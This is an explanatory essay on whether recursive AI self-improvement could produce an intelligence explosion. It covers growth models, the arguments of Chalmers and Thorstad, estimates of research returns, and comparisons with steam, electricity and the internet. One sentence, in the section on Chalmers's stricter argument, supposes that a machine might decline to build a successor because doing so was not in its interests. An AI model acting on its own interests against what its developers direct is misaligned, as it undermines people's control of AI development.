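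The mechanism is a feedback loop between population and technology. A larger population contains more people who might invent a better plough, and everyone can use the plough once it exists. Better techniques let the same land feed more people, some of whom have further ideas. Kremer modelled this with a set of linked equations and found that population and productivity both grew hyperbolically. Unlike von Foerster's curve fitting, Kremer's model shows that the acceleration can continue only if better technology keeps leading to population growth.

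Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, points out that medicine, hygiene and better food had raised the population because more children survived, not because parents had more of them. As fewer children died, families chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Von Foerster and his co-authors had proposed cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. It has since fallen slightly below that level, and the UN now projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

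The blogger Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says that this cancelled a singularity. On his account, population and technology drove each other upwards until population growth slowed, and machinery made up for only part of the loss. He adds that AI might restart the loop, because money could be turned into researchers without population growth. Whether it would depends on how the returns to research compare with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. His suggestion explains why a discarded formula for population growth is being used again to model software.

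### A general test for blow-up

The equation with a power of A is convenient, but nothing guarantees that real growth follows a power. Ord therefore considers any rule of the form dA/dt = f(A), where the speed depends in some way on the present size. At size A, a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting size to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

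t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The curve reaches infinity only if the sum is finite, and it does so at the time the sum gives. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero all the way up, since otherwise growth could stall before reaching the later part of the curve.

The test is easier to picture in terms of doublings. When f(A) is A, every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings take forever. When f(A) is A², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total time is finite. Ord's most interesting case, where f(A) is A log A, lies in between. The nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The growth is therefore faster than any exponential but never reaches a singularity. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 under this rule is squared at equal intervals,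 going to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this rule in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. The choice fits his insistence that growth rates will stay finite.

Some growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For smooth equations, the range of such growth is narrow, and replacing log A with even a slightly higher power of log A brings the singularity back. Ord can imagine A log A arising naturally, for example if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number of colleagues. But he admits that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of this range.

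A short record of growth can prove little about whether a curve reaches a singularity, because the test depends on the whole of f(A), including sizes that nobody has yet observed. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continues, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), which grows faster than an exponential but is finite at every date, even though the first few months look like the start of a hyperbola.

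### How long each round takes

Self-improvement happens in rounds, an important fact that smooth equations leave out. A laboratory has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap before the next round can begin.

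Suppose each round takes three months and adds A² to the current capability, A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 6, then 42, and reaches 1,806 after a year. Three months later it is over three million. The time needed for a doubling shrinks towards zero, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If capability grew continuously under the same rule, it would reach infinity after the first three months.

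So a singularity requires the rounds to shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on meet the condition because they add up to one year, but if the nth round takes 1/n years, the total has no limit. The only other requirement is that capability grows without a ceiling.

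Whether growth reaches a singularity depends surprisingly little on how much each round achieves. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but the rounds shorten only as 1/n, so there is no singularity. In another, the nth round adds just 1/n to A, but the rounds shorten as 1/n^1.01, so A reaches infinity in about a hundred times the length of the first round.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and take two years to double the computers' speed. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord regards this as instructive but impractical, since faster chips have needed ever more labour and money, and factories can't produce a new generation of them instantly.

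Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of the model's capability, so the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. If generation times have a minimum, and each generation improves capability by a fixed proportion, growth eventually becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Ord finds this sequence plausible: human-speed exponential growth, acceleration as machines take over and generations shorten, machine-speed exponential growth, and finally a plateau. The 3-month floor in the first table produces the middle part of this sequence.

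Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in a different way in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their model, an improvement adds to the AI workforce only after a deployment delay, while the difficulty of finding the next idea depends on the latest software. They prove that any fixed delay prevents progress from becoming infinite in finite time, however strong the returns to research. In any period as long as the delay, the workforce depends only on improvements made before the period began. That workforce is finite, so progress during the period is also finite, and the same argument applies to the next period.

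Growth is still fast with the delay. With a three-month delay and the illustrative values, the logarithm of capability itself eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof depends on where the delay is placed, and doesn't cover a system in which improvements also feed back immediately through a second channel.

Without the delay, the same values give a blow-up after 16.65 months. The calculation uses p equal to 1.39 and a starting growth rate that would double capability in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Because growth speeds up at once, the first doubling takes just under four months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19 months. Li and colleagues say these are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development, and the date's sensitivity to the starting assumptions is a good reason to treat them that way.

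Letting improvements arrive at random in the model leaves the condition for blow-up unchanged but makes its date less predictable. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the explosion comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months in nine cases out of ten. If each doubles capability, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. Large, rare breakthroughs also make the explosion harder to recognise in time. In the 1% case, an ideal observer who sees every improvement, and only has to distinguish steady from accelerating progress of known strength, would need about 6.6 months to do so, with some ten months left on average. When improvements double capability, reaching the same confidence takes about 17 months and leaves less than two. Real observers would do worse, because nobody has a complete list of useful ideas and when they arrived.

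### The measure can make or remove a singularity

Unlike population, intelligence has no agreed unit, so the same growth can be accurately described in different ways. The progress of chess programs, for example, has been roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating of chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

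Taking a logarithm turns an exponential into a straight line, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Ord shows that switching to a measure with a maximum can remove one. For example, if a system fails at 10% of its tasks and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month, the failure rate follows a straight line that reaches zero in month 10. The average number of tasks per failure, however, starts at 10, reaches 20 in month 5, 50 in month 8 and 100 in month 9, and is infinite in month 10. This second curve is exactly the hyperbola with p equal to 2, but its singularity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes.

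Physicists have also had to distinguish real singularities from those produced by a choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon and another at the centre. Decades later, physicists established that the one at the horizon came from the coordinates and that nothing becomes infinite there. The one at the centre remained whatever coordinates they used.

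Ord applies this warning to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. He considers it somewhat like the average time between failures. Even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. It might still lack creativity or learn poorly from a few examples. Computing efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure, since unlimited computing power wouldn't necessarily help with work whose quality no program can score. One measure could therefore reach a singularity in finite time while progress on others remained quite ordinary.

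### Where the formula stops describing the world

For quantities that can't be infinite, modellers treat the singularity as a sign that the equation has stopped applying. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in literal infinity. Alan Chan and colleagues, whose working paper supplied the values Li and colleagues used, also interpret "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their model breaks down. The formula's results support this interpretation, since in the 24-month example it gives a capability of minus 2 for month 36.

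A limit can be present all along without affecting the early data. Population growth has such a limit because, in Ord's terms, the human generation time can't approach zero. On von Foerster's curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before its singularity date. By November 2025 the population would have had to double in six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Even very fast-growing countries have rarely sustained more than about 4% growth a year from births alone, and the curve passes that rate in 2002. So the formula would have failed about a quarter of a century before that date even if parents had never chosen smaller families.

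The usual way to keep a growth model from rising without limit is to add a term that is negligible at first and grows until it cancels further growth. This turns an exponential into an S-shaped curve that levels off, and it can make a hyperbola level off too. Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI, including the limits of silicon chips and a lack of training data. He also warns against assuming that an explosion would stop only at perfect intelligence.

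A formula that must eventually fail can still be useful before it does. If the 24-month loop reached a ceiling at a thousand times its starting capability, the hyperbola could describe nearly all of the growth up to that point. It would put the arrival at the ceiling within a day of month 24, when the formula wrongly predicts infinite capability. If a minimum length for each round took effect at month 21, as in the first table, month 24 would be a much less useful estimate.

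Growth can be dangerous without approaching a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate, and institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond.

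## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The growth formulas describe what would happen if AI systems improved their successors enough, but not whether they will. The classic argument that they will is I. J. Good's, from 1965. Its steps are as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
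3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better machines still, and so on.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion.

The first step is a definition and the second is plainly true. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity* how the third leads to the fourth. People design the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no more intelligent than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any they could, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The second machine surpasses the first as the first surpassed people, so the reasoning repeats.

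This shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the one before. Every machine in the endless series is more intelligent than its maker, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21%. An explosion needs improvements that stay large, and Good gave no reason to expect them. He also assumed that a machine able to design a better one would do so.

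### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent has to say which part is wrong.

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

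Superintelligence here means a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. The condition closes the gap in Good's argument between what machines could do and what they would do, but it also weakens the conclusion. Chalmers thinks that if an explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation or active prevention. A machine might even decline to build a successor because it saw that doing so was not in its interests.

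He also sets loose time limits. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thinks years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps. A superintelligence that arrived after sixty years of steady work would therefore make his conclusion true, but few people would call that an explosion. To conclude that years of progress will be compressed into months, one has to add a claim about speed.

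### Human-level AI and an extendible method

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose have denied that an ordinary computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that Penrose and Dreyfus still allow the brain to be some kind of mechanism, and an artificial system could use the same kind. John Searle's objection that a machine might behave intelligently without understanding anything doesn't affect the argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

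In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at over one half. The philosopher Thorstad, one of the argument's main critics, grants the first premise for the sake of argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

The second premise depends on how people make human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children would not make them far more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the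 learning algorithm or train it for longer.

An opponent could say that humans happen to be at or near the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because it would mean that evolution had only recently reached that limit.

A more specific worry has emerged since he wrote. Language models learn mainly from what people have written, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that already outperform them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, raise this problem and cite a projection that after 2028 there will be too little internet data to sustain even the present rate of progress. The method might therefore extend well up to the human level but poorly beyond it. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided the problem by letting models generate their own attempts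 and learn from the successful ones. This approach also suits much of AI research, where an agent can make a change, run the program and see whether it helped, but it suits biology less because a laboratory test may take weeks.

### Proportionate gains

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, the percentage gain doesn't shrink from one generation to the next. After 49 such gains, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

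Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing helped create the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that large returns continue. Thorstad also argues that it confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, which suggests that his lead in design ability was large. Both criticisms have merit, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

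Thorstad then gives positive reasons to expect the gains to shrink. One is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He thinks AI researchers would face the same decline however clever they were, because the decline comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

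Another reason is bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits matter too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad therefore argues that a claim as extraordinary as sustained explosive growth needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied.

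He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The linear gains in chess and Go partly reflect the logarithmic Elo scale, but those in protein folding and weather prediction don't.

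We can infer from bottlenecks and physical limits that an explosion would end, but not how far it would get first. Thorstad accepts that research in its early stages often has constant or increasing returns, but he denies that these would last while intelligence grew by several orders of magnitude. Much of his case is therefore compatible with a shorter burst of growth.

### If intelligence is not one quantity

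Good's argument and the proportionality thesis both treat intelligence as something a machine can have more or less of. Many researchers deny that any single quantity can be called intelligence. Chalmers answers with a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create better programmers, and a link between that ability and another we care about, such as scientific ability. If programming ability explodes and scientific ability rises with it, scientific ability explodes too.

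This fixes the logic, but the link still has to be shown. Programming ability might improve enormously while the ability to settle a war or be happy did not. Chalmers suggests that a superb designer might be able to build a system with an ability the designer itself lacks, but he calls the strength of such links an open question.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) incorporates the same worry into its model by separating narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems could become very good at raising scores on tests of AI research without improving at most economically valuable work. The loop would then be real, but its effects outside the laboratory would be modest.

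### From intelligence to research labour

Nick Bostrom tried to make the growth claim more exact in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad reports, Bostrom defined a system's rate of improvement as the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. The model requires improvement to become easier as the system gets smarter. Bostrom supported this with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had sustained it, but chipmakers needed about eighteen times as much research effort per doubling in 2014 as in 1971.

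Recent models let ideas get harder to find and ask whether the supply of researchers could grow fast enough to compensate. Chan and colleagues use this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A halves its growth rate.

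While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Suppose, however, that AI systems do all of it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so E doubles whenever A does. Each doubling of A now has two effects on the growth rate. The additional labour multiplies it by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas divides it by 2^β. The returns to research effort compare the two:

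r = λ/β

If r is above 1, the additional labour more than offsets diminishing returns to research, and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

The exponent p from the growth equation is 1 + λ − β in this model, so p and r pass 1 together but measure different things. While r shows whether the loop accelerates, p shows how sharply. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. With λ at 0.2 and β at 0.1, r is still 2, but p is only 1.1 and the acceleration is much gentler. (Confusingly, Ord uses the letter r for the exponent.)

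One can estimate r from the history of chips. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of capacity, which implies an r of about 5. With an r that high, Thorstad's best example of diminishing returns would have produced an explosion if better chips had automatically supplied proportionately more research effort. They didn't, because that effort consisted of people and expensive equipment. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind count spending on equipment as well as labour, which makes r higher than it would be for labour alone.

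### What the estimates of r imply

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and the 90% ranges for two subfields extend below 1, to about 0.7 and 0.4.

Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. Chan and colleagues say this result assumes that AI systems have taken over all of the research, that r stays at its estimated level, and that no other bottleneck appears.

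The average for λ is surprisingly high. Ord explains that economists normally assume λ is at most 1, because a larger team duplicates some of its work. The next table repeats the calculation for lower values, again with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months |
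| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 82% as long | 23 months |
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 89% as long | 37 months |
| 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 108% as long | never |

An r of 1.39 or 1.20 is within the 90% range for all three subfields, and 0.90 is within the range for two of them, so the data can't yet distinguish an explosion from a slowdown. Even the fastest case requires r to stay above 1 while software quality rises about 360-fold. Thorstad says there is no evidence for that kind of sustained return, and an estimate from past data can't provide it.

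Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the estimates. Computing power grew quickly during the years that the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers, which would make r too high. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains at high computing power but relatively small ones at low computing power. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, a rough substitute that could make r too high or too low.

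The model also differs from Good's idea. Because A measures efficiency, Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", in which the artificial researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He considers this something like a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves smarter. The number of researchers could still be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that one researcher's daily work corresponds to about half a million. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

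### Computing power and other frictions

Twenty million researchers would need computing power to run experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) examined whether a shortage of it would stop a loop driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest it would, if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could then run fewer and fewer experiments as its models grew, and additional researchers would mostly wait for computing time. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for large training runs in the same proportion.

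Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Small trials may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones, and they might learn to do it better. This objection seems the most likely of all to determine whether a software explosion is possible, and companies could investigate it with records they already hold.

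Training a leading model can take three months or more, which separately limits the pace of progress. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it, or train more efficiently, but it is unclear how far either approach can go. Ord's work on generation times shows why training time matters for a literal singularity. AI systems may also be unable to take over some tasks, and these would come to limit the pace as everything else got faster.

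Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and are more optimistic about such bottlenecks. Research in one sector raises productivity in others, as when better chips help software researchers, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

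The result matters because it doesn't depend on software alone. A shortage of chips is less serious if AI systems also help design and pay for them. But the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it can't show whether that will happen, and Chan and colleagues say we lack data on the "fast enough" condition.

### How much AI research AI systems do now

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August, up from about 1% in early 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and it sells them, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The upward trend is harder to doubt, since OpenAI and Google also describe AI assistance in nearly all of their technical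 work.

The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher works only twice as fast, because the other work, including choosing what to try and judging whether the results mean anything, still takes as long as before.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this half directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions from two good unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The two papers' authors then graded the results. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

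The questions were open-ended, unlike those in most benchmarks, and the graders knew the subject far better than an overworked conference reviewer would. But the graders may have favoured answers that resembled their own, and two papers are a very small sample. Chan and colleagues also cite some evidence in the other direction. AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and an automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

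Researchers had expected this difficulty. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that generating ideas is easy and that the real obstacle is telling good ones from bad.

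Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but sixteen had technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of a shortage of computing power. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false, and sceptics pointed out that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate.

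The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, most of whom didn't take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion meant a self-sustaining process with exponential growth. Someone could accept exponential growth and still reject the faster-than-exponential growth that an r above 1 implies.

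Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply the strengths of its links, such as how much a better model raises research output and how much additional research improves the next model. Their back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues also state that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they cite the same calculation, so their paper is not independent confirmation. The finding is compatible with an r above 1, because the estimates of r describe a loop that no longer includes people.

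Outsiders can't improve much on these calculations without better data. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. A proper estimate of r requires that breakdown, and observing the pace of progress can't replace it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a threshold, similar to r, at which improvements start to compound from one development cycle to the next. In that model, AI development can cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and can also advance rapidly without crossing it.

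## Telling a singularity from ordinary technological progress

Outsiders can't yet measure the self-improvement loop inside AI companies, but they can look for its effects. Four effects might mark a difference in kind from ordinary progress:

- Economic growth speeds up and goes on speeding up.
- Human labour stops limiting how fast new things are invented.
- The change spreads across the whole economy.
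- Institutions such as laws and schools can't adapt in time, meaning before another change of similar size arrives.

These marks can separate a singularity from ordinary progress only if ordinary progress lacks them. Steam, electricity and the internet are good test cases, because each changed daily life enormously but nobody now calls them singularities.

### Steam, electricity and the internet

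Economic growth sped up in the age of steam. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The doubling that ended in 1765 took about 200 years, the next took 100, and the one that ended in 1900 took 40. Steam was only one of many inventions behind this, but the period arguably shows the acceleration in growth that would distinguish a singularity from ordinary progress.

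The case for electricity is weaker. World output kept accelerating until 1975, having doubled in the previous 15 years. But according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The acceleration in world output therefore came from faster population growth and from poorer countries catching up.

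The internet raised productivity growth only temporarily. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) describes high US productivity growth in the late 1990s, as computers and the internet spread, and a long period of low growth in the 2010s.

Kurzweil would object to judging technologies one at a time. As Fisher and Severini explain, he expects each technology to follow an S-curve and level off, while the technologies that succeed it keep the overall trend going. That is a reasonable point about steam, but it doesn't explain why world output has taken 20 years or more to double since 1975, even though computers improved throughout.

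Human labour still limited invention after all three technologies arrived. Engineers had to think of better engines for steam-powered mills, and scientists had to read the papers that the internet helped them find. The economist Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calls the three technologies multipliers of human work, whereas a singularity would replace human intelligence. In his example of an aircraft's crew, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite, because the aircraft then flies without any pilots.

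Electricity reached almost every home and workplace in rich countries, and steam and the internet reached most industries, if unevenly. Wide use therefore doesn't distinguish a singularity from ordinary progress, although a technology that stayed in one industry could hardly be a singularity.

Institutions adapted to all three, though often late. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Britain didn't appoint its first factory inspectors until 1833, after generations of children had worked in the mills. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, more than twenty years after the web began reaching ordinary homes. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which announces a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, the economist Anton Korinek says that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies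 decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years".

| Mark | Steam | Electricity | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth keeps speeding up | Yes, for over a century, along with other inventions | In the world total, but not per person in leading economies | No, only a burst |
| Human labour stops limiting invention | No | No | No |
| Spreads across the whole economy | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
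| Institutions can't adapt in time | No, but they were late | No | No, but they were late |

A singularity is supposed to stop labour from limiting invention, and this is the only sign of one that would be entirely new. Rising growth is easier to measure, but it has happened before.

### Hanson's growth modes

The growth rate of world output may have risen in jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a model to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. It divides this history into modes, each with exponential growth at its own steady rate.

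| Mode | Began to dominate | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry looks odd because the model allows modes to overlap. Farming competed with foraging for land and labour, so it took over relatively sharply. Industry and farming helped each other, so the model makes that transition very gradual, with its halfway point in 2020. Hanson says this is why output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, instead of every 6.3 years.

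Economies grew about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every one to three weeks. Hanson suggested that this could happen within a century and that, if growth met no limits, the economy could grow more in six years than in the previous two million.

A single jump of this kind would raise the growth rate once and then hold it steady, but jumps could follow one another. In a comment on a later essay about this history, David Roodman, who has built his own model of long-run growth, points out that after a mode in which output doubles in weeks, another might arrive within days and double output in seconds. Hanson thought growth would reach physical limits within a few decades.

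The forecast of weeks is uncertain because it depends on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, which matches the data almost as well but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. He prefers the first model, although the simpler one did better when he fitted both using only data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century and the preferred model predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

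The record of output also contains just two jumps, and Hanson gets a third only by treating the growth of animal brains over the past 550 million years as an earlier mode. Two or three cases are too few to show how much the size of a jump normally varies.

The early data are worse still. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Michael Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. This also undermines Hanson's model, which uses output figures that DeLong calculated from the same estimates. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foraging and early farming "pretty poor". Garfinkel thinks a one-off rise in the growth rate around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long-standing acceleration.

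The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that discarding the bad data leaves the records since 1500, which show an acceleration. He also considers one continuous process a simpler explanation than several separate exponentials. Roodman's test gives some support to the idea of jumps. When he fitted his continuous model to output up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as the world reached by 1820. He finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and also that the episodes are over.

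History gives us good reason to doubt that growth must stay at 2% or 3% a year, but we can't use it to predict when growth will next jump, or by how much.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for more direct warning signs. He notes that very rapid progress in computing need not speed up the economy. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but US productivity growth peaked in the 1950s. People need physical goods such as food, and producing almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

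The outcome then depends on how easily information can replace those other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which compares the change in the mix of two inputs with the change in their relative price. Suppose a firm spends equal amounts on computing and staff, and the price of computing halves. If the elasticity is 2, the firm will use four times as much computing per worker, and computing's share of its spending will rise to two-thirds. If the elasticity is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, and computing's share will fall to about 41%.

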